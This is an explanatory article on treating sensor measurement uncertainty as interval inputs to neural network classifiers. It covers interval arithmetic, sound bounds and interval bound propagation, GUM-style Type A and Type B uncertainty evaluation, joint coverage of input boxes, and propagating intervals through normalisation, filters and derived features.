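# Measurement uncertainty as interval inputs to neural network classifiers

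## Intervals, classifiers and what it means to propagate a bound

An interval input to a neural network classifier replaces a single measured number with a lower and an upper limit. For example, a thermometer that reads 60 °C and is accurate to within 2 °C gives the interval from 58 to 62 °C. The task is then to find which classes the network can output when the true temperature may lie anywhere in that interval.

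Metrology, the science of measurement, has long treated readings this way. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), which introduces the international guidance on the subject, describes a measurement result as normally having two parts, a measured value and its uncertainty, meaning the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. Most classifiers accept the measured value but have no input for its uncertainty.

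Suppose a monitor on a piece of process equipment uses a small neural network to classify the equipment's state as A, B or C. Its sensors report a temperature of 60 ± 2 °C and a pressure of 110 ± 2 kPa. For inputs of exactly 60 °C and 110 kPa, the network outputs class A. It might output a different class for other values within the sensors' uncertainty, and we need to define some terms before explaining how to check.

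### What the classifier computes

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. For each output, an affine layer multiplies every input by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. An activation function then acts on each sum. The most common, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed.

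The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Many networks add a softmax step, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the prediction.

Suppose the monitor's network, given exactly 60 °C and 110 kPa, produces logits of 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.5 for C. The margin of one class over another is the first class's logit minus the second's, so A has a margin of 1.0 over B and 0.5 over C. Both margins are positive, so A is the predicted class. Margins are the natural quantity to track because adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the margins, the predicted class and the softmax probabilities unchanged.

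This calculation does not use the ± 2. If the display shows 60, the logits are the same and softmax gives A about 51%, whether the thermometer is accurate to 0.1 °C or may be off by 10 °C. Tomy George, Jaulin and colleagues make the general point in *Training Neural Networks on Interval Data* that a data-processing algorithm works on measurement results, which differ somewhat from the actual values, so its output would in general differ from the ideal one even if the algorithm itself were perfect.

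A classifier can report an uncertainty that has no term for measurement uncertainty in its inputs. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) lists five separate sources of uncertainty: measurement uncertainty in new input data, errors in the training data, classes that the chosen inputs cannot fully separate, the choice of model and the fitted parameters. Methods differ in which of these they capture. One of the paper's two case studies detects irregular heart rhythm with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction while switching off random parts of the network. This method reflects uncertainty from both data and model, but it does not model the five sources explicitly.

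### Intervals, boxes and the arithmetic

The interval [a, b] is the set of all numbers from a to b, including both ends. Its half-width is half the distance between the ends, so a reading x ± Δ gives the interval [x − Δ, x + Δ] with half-width Δ. An exact number x, such as a count, is written [x, x]. An interval gives no information about which of its values are more likely, and using one does not assume that they are all equally likely.

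With several features, each gets its own interval, and together the intervals form a box. For the monitor, the box is a rectangle spanning temperatures from 58 to 62 °C and pressures from 108 to 112 kPa. It contains every combination of the two, including the highest temperature with the lowest pressure, even if the equipment cannot physically produce that combination. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes, for engineering models, that each uncertain parameter varies independently within its own limits. A box cannot represent dependence between features. For example, if two features always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, the possible inputs lie on the diagonal of a square, but the smallest box containing them is the whole square.

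Three rules of arithmetic carry most of the load:

- To add two intervals, add the lower limits and add the upper limits: [1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205].
- To subtract, take the second interval's upper limit from the first one's lower limit, and its lower limit from the first one's upper limit: [58, 62] − [20, 21] = [37, 42].
- To multiply by a constant, multiply both limits, and swap them if the constant is negative: −3 × [1, 2] = [−6, −3].

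Half-widths add under subtraction, as they do under addition. In the second line, the half-widths are 2 and 0.5, and the difference has a half-width of 2.5. Under these rules errors never cancel, which is right for two separate instruments whose errors may shift the result in the same direction.

These rules are enough for an affine layer, because its weights are constants. ReLU and most other activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so evaluating them at the two limits of the input interval gives the limits of the result. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) also relies on this property. Propagating a bound means running the network on the input box with every ordinary operation replaced by its interval version, which gives an interval for each logit.

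Some researchers, including Faza and colleagues, use the term "interval neural network" for networks whose weights are intervals. The networks discussed here have ordinary weights and only their inputs are uncertain, so a trained classifier can take interval inputs without retraining.

### Exact range and sound bound

The exact range of an output is the smallest interval that contains every value the output takes over the input box. Its lower end is the output's minimum over the box, and its upper end is the maximum. Finding both ends means solving two optimisation problems per output. These generally have no simple solution, because a network's output can rise and fall several times as an input increases.

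Evaluating a network only at the corners of the input box can miss part of its output range. For example, the two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so it outputs 1 at both ends of [−1, 1], but its exact range over that interval is [0, 1]. A numerical search has a milder form of this problem, because if it misses the true peak, it returns an interval that is too narrow, with no sign of the error. Some methods find the exact range, but the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. When the book appeared, these methods had scaled to networks of around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which were small by the standards of the time.

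A sound bound is a practical substitute for the exact range. It is a computed interval that contains the exact range and may be wider, so the network's true output lies inside it for every input in the box. Each of the interval rules above is sound, and applying them in sequence is also sound, because if the limits going into a layer contain every possible value, so do the limits coming out. A calculation that handles one operation at a time can therefore prove a bound on the output of the whole network.

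What it cannot promise is a narrow result. The textbook gives a deliberately silly network as an illustration. One node takes an input x and negates it, a second adds the result to x, so the output is x − x and always equals 0. Let x range over [0, 1]. The exact range is [0, 0]. Interval arithmetic negates [0, 1] to get [−1, 0], then adds:

[0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1].

The bound is sound because it contains 0. It would be the exact range of x − y if x and y were two separate quantities, each in [0, 1]. But here there is only one quantity, and the two pairs of limits don't record that they came from the same reading. This widening is called the dependency problem. It occurs throughout real networks because every neuron in a layer reuses the same inputs.

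The width of a computed interval comes partly from real variation in the output as the input moves within its limits, and partly from the method of calculation. Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues call the second part overestimation in *Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning*, and their figures show how much it depends on the method. Over [−2, 2], the activation function tanh has an exact range of about [−0.964, 0.964]. A single approximating polynomial gave a bound of [−4.306, 4.306], and splitting [−2, 2] into three pieces narrowed it to [−1.378, 1.378]. Both bounds include values that tanh never takes for any input. Because tanh is an increasing function, evaluating it at −2 and 2 gives the exact range.

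If a sound lower bound on the margin of A over B is positive, A beats B everywhere in the box, even if the arithmetic is crude. If the bound is not positive, the measurement uncertainty may be large enough for B to match or beat A, or the arithmetic may have made the bound too loose. We can't tell which from the interval alone.

An engineer can instead feed the same lower and upper limits into an ordinary network as extra input numbers and train it to output its own lower and upper limits, but this method has no such guarantee. Faza and colleagues call it the naive approach and include it in their comparison. The network's structure does not prevent the predicted lower limit from exceeding the upper one, so the version they describe adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage this. The result may be a good estimate of the output interval, but it is not a sound bound.

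### Measurement error first, adversaries later

Interval arithmetic is much older than neural networks, and scientists used it early on to track how measurement errors accumulate through a calculation. Its first use in classifiers had the same purpose. In *Learning Algorithms of Neural Networks for Interval-Valued Data*, Omae, Fujioka and colleagues (1991) considered samples whose attributes fluctuate or cannot be measured precisely. An earlier method for such data used a linear function and worked only when the two groups were linearly separable. Omae and colleagues replaced the linear function with a three-layer network and extended every unit to accept and output intervals.

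Their first test used six boxes in two dimensions, three from each group, and a network with five hidden units. After training with a rule that penalised the worst output over each box, the output intervals all lay within [0.96, 1.00] for the group with target 1 and within [0.00, 0.02] for the group with target 0. They also trained an ordinary network on only the four corners of each box. It classified every corner correctly but failed to classify all the boxes, because correct outputs at the corners do not guarantee correct outputs elsewhere in the box. Four years later, *Interval neural networks* (1995), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave the limited accuracy of instruments as one reason for interval data and allowed for a mixture of intervals and exact numbers.

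The second origin is research on adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberately chosen changes to an input, often an image, that make a network misclassify it. Testing a network against known attacks can't show that a cleverer attack would fail, so researchers looked for proofs that cover every small change at once. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used interval arithmetic for this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, and the method is still called interval bound propagation, or IBP. It was attractive because bounding the outputs over a whole set of images takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is little enough to build into the training loss.

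The "ε-ball" is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Despite its name, it is a box, in which a pixel with original value x gets the interval [x − ε, x + ε] and every pixel has the same half-width. A measurement box differs only in that each feature has its own half-width, and the interval rules work for unequal half-widths too. A sound bound covers every point in the box, so it holds whether an adversary chose the input or a sensor error produced it.

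A single ε makes sense for pixels, which share one scale, but makes little sense for degrees and kilopascals. The monitor's half-widths are 2 degrees and 2 kilopascals, but on the scale that the network uses, they become 0.2 for temperature and 0.1 for pressure. If the software accepts only one ε, setting it to 0.2 covers every reading that the sensors allow but doubles the width of the pressure interval, and therefore the area of the box. Setting it to 0.1 leaves out half of the temperatures that the sensor allows, so the guarantee no longer covers them.

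Some work on adversarial robustness replaces the single ε with a separate limit for each feature. In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) search for the largest box within which the prediction provably does not change, whereas with measurement uncertainty the box is known at the start. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) starts from a given box, as is usual, and reports larger certification margins with unequal limits than with equal ones in a spam detection task.

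More recently, Faza and colleagues have applied two tools from adversarial robustness, IBP and its more elaborate relative CROWN, to engineering models whose interval inputs represent uncertain physical quantities. This combination is still fairly rare for classifiers. *Exploration of Interval Neural Networks for Handling Uncertainty* describes interval arithmetic as under-explored for this purpose, partly because people worry that the intervals will be too wide at the output to be informative. Its own experiments still use images, with every pixel perturbed by a known ε.

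Adversarial perturbations and measurement errors can be propagated with the same arithmetic, but their bounds have different meanings. In adversarial work, the researcher chooses ε to set how large a change the proof will cover, so the number can't be factually wrong. The ± 2 °C on a thermometer is a factual claim. If the thermometer reads 60 °C but the true temperature is 63 °C, even a flawless calculation over 58 to 62 °C proves nothing about the equipment.

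## Deriving an interval from what is known about a measurement

An engineer has to find out what a ± figure means before using it as a half-width. *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) points out that the second number in a result such as 12.43 ± 0.09 may be a standard deviation, the standard error of an average or the half-width of a range that should enclose the value. For a thermometer reading of 60 ± 2 °C, the interval from 58 to 62 °C always contains the true temperature if the 2 is a limit that the error never exceeds, but misses it almost one time in three if the 2 is the standard deviation of normally distributed errors.

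The standard vocabulary comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually called the GUM. A standard uncertainty, u, is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Multiplying it by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, gives an expanded uncertainty. This is the half-width of a coverage interval, which JCGM (2011) defines as an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability, based on the information available. A bound is a stronger claim because it leaves no probability outside the interval. Either can supply the half-width of an interval input, but a conclusion about the output can't be certain if the input is only a 95% interval.

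Metrologists are still debating the definition of measurement uncertainty, but the arithmetic is the same under the current and proposed definitions. BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* (2025) gives the current definition as a number that describes the dispersion of the values attributed to a quantity. It also gives a proposed replacement, the "remaining doubt" wording that JCGM used in its 2023 introduction. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two-thirds of about 450 respondents favoured the new wording, but half wanted more justification, and the next draft of the vocabulary keeps the current definition.

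### Type A and Type B evaluation

A Type A evaluation applies statistics to repeated readings, while a Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a datasheet, a calibration certificate or experience with similar instruments. Both methods produce a standard deviation.

*The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, works through a Type A example. Five thermometer readings of 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C have a mean of 23.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.29 °C. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives 0.13 °C, the standard uncertainty of the mean. A monitor that classifies each new reading separately should use 0.29 °C, because it does not average readings.

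Five readings give only a rough standard deviation. JCGM puts the relative uncertainty of that standard deviation at 36%, falling to 24% for ten readings and 10% for fifty. Repeating a measurement also can't reveal an error that is the same in every reading, such as a thermometer that always reads 1 °C too high.

Type B evaluation covers that kind of error. If a certificate gives an uncertainty of 240 µg at three standard deviations, the standard uncertainty is 80 µg. If it gives a 99% interval, the usual step is to assume a normal distribution and divide the half-width by 2.58. Often the only information is that the error lies between −a and +a. The rectangular model then treats every error between those limits as equally likely and every error outside them as impossible. Its variance is the average squared error,

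(1/2a) ∫ e² de from −a to a = a²/3,

so u = a/√3, or about 0.58a.

*Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty*, from the US national measurement institute NIST, describes a uniform distribution as a reasonable default when only the limits ± a are known. This gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3. If errors near the centre are more likely, a triangular distribution gives a/√6, and a normal distribution with the limits at three standard deviations gives a/3. For limits of ± 2 °C, the three distributions give 1.15, 0.82 and 0.67 °C, so the choice of distribution changes the standard uncertainty by a factor of up to 1.7.

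These formulas turn limits into standard deviations because the GUM combines standard deviations. An interval input needs limits, so an engineer who already has them should use them directly. Converting ± 2 °C to u = 1.15 °C and then multiplying by k = 2 gives ± 2.31 °C, which is wider than the original limits. Using u as the half-width is a worse mistake, since under the rectangular model that interval contains the true value only 58% of the time.

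Limits may also change with the reading and with the age of the calibration. In an example from JCGM, a voltmeter's accuracy between one and two years after calibration is 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the range. For a reading of 0.928571 V on the 1 V range, the interval has a half-width of 15 µV. Software that builds intervals for such an instrument needs the formula and the calibration date. The monitor's pressure sensor could have a simpler specification, such as an accuracy of 1% of a 200 kPa full scale, which gives ±2 kPa at every reading.

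### When only a bound is available

To learn how an instrument's errors are distributed, a laboratory compares it repeatedly with a much more accurate one. Tomy George and colleagues describe two cases where this doesn't happen. The first is state-of-the-art measurement, where no better instrument exists. Kreinovich, in *Data Analytics Beyond Traditional Probabilistic Approach to Uncertainty*, gives the example of the Hubble telescope, which would need a far more accurate telescope floating beside it. The second case, which is much more common, is a factory that uses cheap sensors and relies on the manufacturer's bound on the error, because calibrating each sensor would cost far more than the sensor did. A partial calibration may narrow down the possible distributions without identifying a single one.

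Datasheets do not always give a guaranteed bound. UKAS notes that specifications sometimes come with a coverage probability such as 95% or 99%, in which case the true value can fall outside the stated limits. Where the specification gives no probability, UKAS recommends the rectangular model. Tomy George and colleagues argue that a manufacturer must supply some guaranteed bound, because without one any true value would be possible and the device would not be a measuring instrument, but this is too optimistic about datasheets.

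Ferson and colleagues object to that model when there is no evidence about which values inside the limits are more likely, because it treats a lack of knowledge as randomness. JCGM defends the model by arguing that a probability can express a degree of belief. JCGM also argues against deliberately "safe" figures, because overstating uncertainty can lead people to buy needlessly expensive instruments or discard good products, and because it is usually impossible to say in which direction an error would be safe.

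Overstating the half-width of an input interval is safer than understating it. If a class has the highest score everywhere in a wide box, it also has the highest score everywhere in any smaller box inside it. Too large a half-width may leave the class undecided, which can cause problems, but only too small a half-width can make a false conclusion appear proved. A proof should therefore start from bounds on the measurement error, while the realistic standard uncertainty is better for a statement about probability.

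### From instrument data to a half-width

The procedure for one sensor is:

1. Define the quantity that the classifier needs. A thermometer on the outside of a vessel does not measure the temperature of the liquid inside, and the difference is a source of error.
2. Correct every known error. If the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high, subtracting this gives 59.5 ± 2.0 °C. Leaving it in and widening the interval gives 60 ± 2.5 °C, which is 1 °C wider in total.
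3. List the remaining sources of error and find a half-width for each, noting whether it is a limit or has a coverage probability.
4. Add the half-widths and round the total up, never down.
5. Subtract the total from the corrected reading and add it to the corrected reading to get the two ends of the interval.

In step 3, it is easy to count the same error twice. If the manufacturer's accuracy figure already includes the scatter between readings, a separate allowance for scatter makes the interval wider than it needs to be.

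Suppose the monitor's thermometer has three sources of error. Its calibration is accurate to ± 1.5 °C, including scatter, and its readings may have drifted by ± 0.4 °C since calibration. Its display moves in steps of 0.2 °C, so rounding adds an error of up to half a step, or ± 0.1 °C. These limits add up to 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.0 °C, which gives the example's ± 2 °C. The total error reaches 2.0 °C only if all three errors are at their limits and have the same sign.

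The GUM's method instead adds variances, which assumes that the errors are independent and often partly cancel. Under the rectangular model, the combined standard uncertainty is

u = √((1.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²)/3) = √(2.42/3) ≈ 0.90 °C,

and the expanded uncertainty at k = 2 is about 1.80 °C.

People often read k = 2 as "95%", but here that is wrong. It is about right for a normal distribution, and a sum of several comparable errors is usually close to normal. In this example, calibration contributes 93% of the variance, so the total error keeps much of the rectangular shape of the calibration error. JCGM and UKAS both warn about this case. Working out the distribution of the sum of the three rectangular errors gives these figures:

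| Half-width | Where it comes from | Chance that it contains the true temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 °C | One standard uncertainty | About 60% |
| 1.56 °C | 95% interval for the summed errors | 95% |
| 1.80 °C | Expanded uncertainty, k = 2 | About 99.4% |
| 2.00 °C | Sum of the three limits | 100% |

The first three rows hold only if the errors are independent and have rectangular distributions, while the last requires only that each error stay within its limits. An engineer who wants to prove something about every possible temperature should use ± 2.0 °C, and one who wants a 95% statement and trusts the error model could use ± 1.56 °C. The ± 1.80 °C interval is also a probability statement, because it leaves out temperatures that the sensor's limits allow.

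If the ± 1.5 °C came from a calibration certificate as an expanded uncertainty at k = 2, adding the limits for drift and rounding would still give 2.0 °C. However, because one term in the sum is a coverage interval, the total would be one too, and it would contain the true temperature with a probability of at least about 95%, assuming normally distributed calibration errors.

Kreinovich shows how much the two ways of combining errors can differ. If a calculation adds n measured values, each known to within ± 1, the sum may be wrong by as much as n. But if the errors are independent and each has a rectangular distribution, the standard deviation of the sum is only √(n/3). For 100 values, the worst case is ± 100, while six standard deviations is about ± 35. Most of this difference comes from assuming independence, because if all 100 errors were identical, the sum could be off by 100 even with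 a rectangular distribution.

The worst-case figure is also unsuitable for later calculations that add variances, where JCGM warns that a maximum error has no clear meaning. Each source's limits and standard uncertainty are therefore worth recording separately, which also allows the intervals to be compared with probabilistic methods such as Monte Carlo simulation.

### Joint coverage of a box

The true input is in the box only if every feature is in its own interval. If each interval has 95% coverage and the errors are independent, two features give a box with about 90% coverage. Ten features give

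0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The true input would then lie outside the box about 40% of the time, even though each sensor performs as specified. No proof about the box would apply to those inputs.

The union bound gives a simple correction. The probability that at least one interval misses its true value is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of missing. To keep that sum to 5% with ten features, each interval needs 99.5% coverage. For normal errors, this raises the coverage factor from 1.96 to about 2.81 and makes every side of the box 43% longer. With 100 features, each interval needs 99.95% coverage, and the factor is about 3.48.

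The union bound doesn't require independence, and it is only slightly stricter than necessary when the errors are independent, because ten features then need exactly 99.49% coverage each instead of 99.5%. When the errors are closely related, it can make the intervals much wider than necessary. If all ten intervals always miss together, 95% coverage for each is enough.

Bounds need no such correction, because if every limit holds, the box contains the true values for any number of features. But someone may have misread a datasheet or overlooked a source of error, and the chance of at least one such mistake also grows with the number of features.

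What 95% means also depends on the source of the error. A calibration error usually stays much the same from one reading to the next, so if the 5% chance of a miss comes from calibration, roughly one sensor in twenty will have intervals that miss the true value nearly all the time. A monitor that uses such a sensor will get far less than 95% coverage.

### Errors with no limit

Electronic noise is often close to normally distributed. NIST notes that no finite limits contain 100% of a normal distribution, although three standard deviations on either side of the mean contain 99.73%. An engineer who represents such noise as an interval therefore has to choose how much of the distribution to leave out.

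An interval with very high coverage is easy to calculate but hard to justify. If the errors are exactly normal, an interval extending six standard deviations either side of the mean leaves out about two values in a billion. But according to JCGM, so little is usually known about the extremes of a distribution that even a 99% interval is difficult to defend. Sensors also fail in ways that a normal distribution doesn't account for, such as a loose connection.

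One interval can cover both bounded errors and noise. Suppose the monitor's thermometer has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, in addition to the errors covered by the ± 2.0 °C limits. Adding three standard deviations widens the interval to ± 2.3 °C. If the original limits hold, this interval contains the true temperature with a probability of at least 99.73%, regardless of how the other errors are distributed.

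### Errors shared by several sensors

Sensors calibrated against the same reference share its error. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors of 1,000 Ω against one standard that has an uncertainty of 0.1 Ω, then connects them in series. Adding variances as if the errors were independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 Ω for the total. The correct figure is 1 Ω, because all ten errors have the same sign and size.

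A box handles that sum correctly, since it includes the corner where every error is at its upper limit, but it does badly with differences. Suppose a network uses the difference between two thermometers, each accurate to ± 2.0 °C, and that ± 1.5 °C of this is an error they share. The shared part cancels, so the difference is accurate to ± 1.0 °C. The box gives ± 4.0 °C, which is still sound but four times as wide as it should be, because it allows the shared error from the reference to make one thermometer read too high and the other too low.

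JCGM handles shared influences by making them separate inputs. The true temperatures become t1 = r1 + s + e1 and t2 = r2 + s + e2, where r1 and r2 are the readings, s is the shared error and e1 and e2 are the individual errors. The shared error cancels in t1 − t2. A classifier can benefit from this if an engineer merges these formulas into its first affine layer, so that s appears only once in each neuron's sum. Computing separate intervals for t1 and t2 first ignores the fact that they share s. Even with the merged formulas, ordinary interval arithmetic no longer tracks s after the first layer.

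### Rounded, censored and missing readings

Some recorded values represent intervals even without instrument error. A temperature stored as 60 °C after rounding to the nearest degree could have been anywhere from 59.5 to 60.5 °C. If the software cuts off the decimals instead, the range is 60 to 61 °C. Either error adds to the sensor's error and occurs each time a system stores the value with fewer digits.

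Ferson and colleagues list several other sources of interval data, including values sorted into coarse categories, events observed only periodically, and censored measurements, where the instrument shows only that a value is above or below some limit. If a concentration is below an instrument's detection limit of 0.5 mg/L, the interval is 0 to 0.5 mg/L, with the upper end raised by any error in the detection limit. A pressure gauge reading at the top of its 200 kPa scale gives a lower limit of 200 kPa, less the gauge's error. The upper limit must come from other information, such as the pressure at which a safety valve opens.

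A missing value can be entered as the full physical range of the quantity. If the monitor loses its pressure sensor and the equipment can't operate outside 90 to 130 kPa, the interval is 90 to 130 kPa. The usual alternative, filling the gap with an average from the training data, gives the network one precise number that may be wrong. The full range still contains the true pressure even if the sensor failed because the pressure was unusual. The range of pressures in the training data is not a safe substitute, because the equipment may operate outside it.

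A recent reading can narrow the range. If the pressure was 110 ± 2 kPa five minutes ago and can't change by more than 1 kPa per minute, it must now be between 103 and 117 kPa. A very wide interval may leave every class possible, in which case the classifier needs the missing measurement.

### Finding bounds that are too narrow or too wide

The direct way to test an interval is to measure something whose value is already known. NIST recommends repeatedly measuring stable objects, called check standards, and plotting the results over time on control charts. If the reference is accurate to ± 0.1 °C, one discrepancy of more than 2.1 °C disproves a thermometer's ± 2.0 °C limit. A 95% coverage interval, however, should miss about five times in 100 independent checks, and fifteen misses would be strong evidence that it is too narrow.

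Showing at the 5% significance level that an interval's coverage exceeds 95% takes at least 59 independent checks without a miss. Checks of one thermometer repeated 59 times in a week are not independent, because its calibration error is the same each time.

Comparing two sensors that measure the same quantity is a cheaper way to test their error limits. Readings of 58 ± 2 °C and 63 ± 2 °C give intervals of 56 to 60 °C and 61 to 65 °C, which don't overlap. If both sensors are at the same temperature, at least one of the ±2 °C limits is wrong. Overlap would be much weaker evidence that the limits are right, because both sensors may have the same error.

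Bounds that are too wide are harder to identify. One sign is that many sensors, checked under the full range of operating conditions, have errors well inside the limits. Steady readings do not show that bounds are too wide, because a thermometer can repeat the same wrong value all day. An interval that includes impossible values, such as a negative concentration, is also too wide, and it can be cut back to the physical range without excluding any possible true value.

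When the interval is too wide to be useful, the list of sources shows where spending money would narrow it most. Eliminating both drift and rounding from the monitor's thermometer would reduce the interval's half-width only from 2.0 to 1.5 °C. A better calibration, good to ± 0.3 °C, would reduce it to 0.8 °C.

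## Carrying the intervals through preprocessing

The limits on a datasheet apply to a sensor's raw readings, in degrees or kilopascals. Most classifiers receive processed numbers, such as rescaled readings, averages, ratios or histograms. An engineer therefore has to apply the same processing to each interval before giving it to the network.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network's unitless inputs with claims about physical quantities. Their example is a car with a position sensor accurate to ± 0.25 m, on a road 6 m wide. The network's safety condition must therefore hold for readings x from −3.25 to 3.25 m. The network receives (x + 4)/8, so the proof has to cover inputs from about 0.094 to 0.906. Their tool lets an engineer write the condition in metres and converts it to the network's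 input scale.

### Normalisation

The monitor's software normalises temperature as (T − 50)/10 and pressure as (p − 100)/20. Applying these formulas to the limits gives

x1: [(58 − 50)/10, (62 − 50)/10] = [0.8, 1.2], or 1.0 ± 0.2

x2: [(108 − 100)/20, (112 − 100)/20] = [0.4, 0.6], or 0.5 ± 0.1.

Subtracting a constant moves an interval without changing its width, so only the divisor affects the half-width. Applying the full temperature formula to a half-width of 2 gives (2 − 50)/10 = −4.8, which is meaningless.

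These constants stay fixed after training. Some software instead normalises each reading against the current window of data, so the window's mean is uncertain too. If a window holds ten temperatures, each ± 2 °C, the difference between one reading and the mean has a half-width of 3.6 °C. The worst case occurs when that reading is 2 °C too high and the other nine are 2 °C too low.

### Monotone transforms and clipping

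As with ReLU, evaluating an increasing function such as a logarithm at the two limits gives the new limits. A decreasing function such as 1/x, for positive x, swaps the upper and lower limits. The transformed reading may no longer be midway between the limits. For a concentration of 0.5 ± 0.4 mg/L, the base-10 logarithm ranges from −1.00 to −0.05, while the logarithm of the reading is −0.30. Software should therefore store the two limits instead of a reading and a half-width.

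A concentration below a detection limit of 0.5 mg/L gives the interval [0, 0.5], whose logarithm has no finite lower limit. Programmers often avoid this by adding a small constant before taking the logarithm. With log₁₀(x + 0.01), the interval becomes [−2.00, −0.29], but with a constant of 0.0001 it would extend down to −4. The constant hardly affects ordinary readings, but it determines most of the width of an interval that starts at zero.

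Squaring is neither increasing nor decreasing over an interval that contains zero. The square of a number in [−1, 2] lies in [0, 4], but multiplying the interval by itself gives [−2, 4]. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta, in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, give a separate rule for powers that avoids this overestimate, along with rules for the minimum and maximum of two intervals.

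The minimum and maximum rules cover clipping, which replaces any value outside a permitted range with the nearest end of that range. If the software clips a feature to between 0 and 1, [0.9, 1.1] becomes [0.9, 1.0], and [1.1, 1.3] becomes the single number 1. Reducing the second interval to a single number is sound because the network receives exactly 1 whatever the true value in [1.1, 1.3].

Thresholds are harder to handle. If the software treats values above and below a threshold differently, and the interval contains the threshold, the calculation has to follow both branches and keep an interval that covers both results. Histograms have the same problem at every bin edge. Suppose two values, 0.9 ± 0.2 and 1.1 ± 0.2, lie near a bin edge at 1. Each could fall in either bin, so each bin's count could be 0, 1 or 2. The counts must add up to 2, but the resulting box also includes impossible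 cases, such as both bins being empty or both having a count of 2.

### Linear filters

A linear filter outputs a weighted sum of readings. If each reading is accurate to ± Δ, the output interval's half-width is Δ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The average of ten temperatures, each accurate to ± 2 °C, is therefore still accurate only to ± 2 °C, because all ten errors could be +2 °C. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of independent errors, but not the worst-case error.

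Filters that respond to change can widen the interval. Speech software commonly subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, as Ryou, Chen and colleagues describe in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). If each sample has a half-width of Δ, the result has a half-width of 1.97Δ. An error shared by both samples would mostly cancel, leaving only 0.03Δ, but a box cannot represent that the errors are the same.

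Some filters also reuse their own earlier outputs. Take

y(k) = x(k) + y(k−1) − 0.5·y(k−2),

starting from zero. One reading of 1 followed by zeros produces the outputs 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0 and so on. The absolute values add up to 10/3, so the output's half-width can never exceed 3.33Δ. Interval arithmetic applied one step at a time gives a far worse answer, because it treats y(k−1) and y(k−2) as independent when both contain the same earlier readings. Its half-width reaches 46.75Δ at the tenth reading and keeps growing.

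*Applying the Z-transform for the static analysis of floating-point numerical filters* (2007) avoids this by bounding the filter's response as a whole. It also explains that no such bound exists for an unstable filter, which can turn bounded readings into arbitrarily large outputs.

### Features that use a reading more than once

Suppose two gas sensors read x = 10 ± 1 and y = 10 ± 1, and the network's input is the first gas's share of the total, x/(x + y). Direct interval arithmetic divides [9, 11] by [18, 22], which gives

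[9/22, 11/18] ≈ [0.409, 0.611].

The lower limit uses x = 9 in the numerator and x = 11 in the denominator, which is impossible. Kosheleva and colleagues point out that dividing the numerator and denominator by x gives an equivalent formula, 1/(1 + y/x), in which each reading appears only once. The calculation then goes as follows:

- y/x lies in [9/11, 11/9] ≈ [0.818, 1.222].
- 1 + y/x lies in [1.818, 2.222].
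- 1/(1 + y/x) lies in [0.45, 0.55].

This is the exact range, since 9/(9 + 11) = 0.45 and 11/(11 + 9) = 0.55. The direct calculation made the interval twice as wide as it should be.

The improvement follows from a 1966 theorem by Ramon Moore, which *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) restates. If a function is continuous over the box and each variable appears at most once in its formula, interval arithmetic gives the exact range. The rewritten ratio divides by x, so it fails if x can be 0. A simpler method works for positive readings and also allows x = 0. The share rises with x and falls with y, so its minimum is at the lowest x and highest y, and its maximum is at the highest x and lowest y.

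Some expressions can't be rewritten to give the exact range in every case. Kosheleva and colleagues prove this for x³ − xy, even with a broad choice of basic interval operations. The range of x³ − xy is still easy to find with calculus.

Variance is a common feature that uses every reading several times, so direct interval arithmetic overestimates its range. For three readings of 10 ± 1, it gives a variance between 0 and 4, but the exact maximum is about 0.89, with two readings at one limit and the third at the other. Černý, Rada and Sokol (2019), in *The algorithm by Ferson et al. is surprisingly fast*, explain that the minimum is easy to compute, but finding the maximum is NP-hard in general. The maximum is always at a corner of the box, and n readings give 2ⁿ corners. The algorithm they study rules out most of these, and takes almost linear time on average if the intervals' centres and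 half-widths are random.

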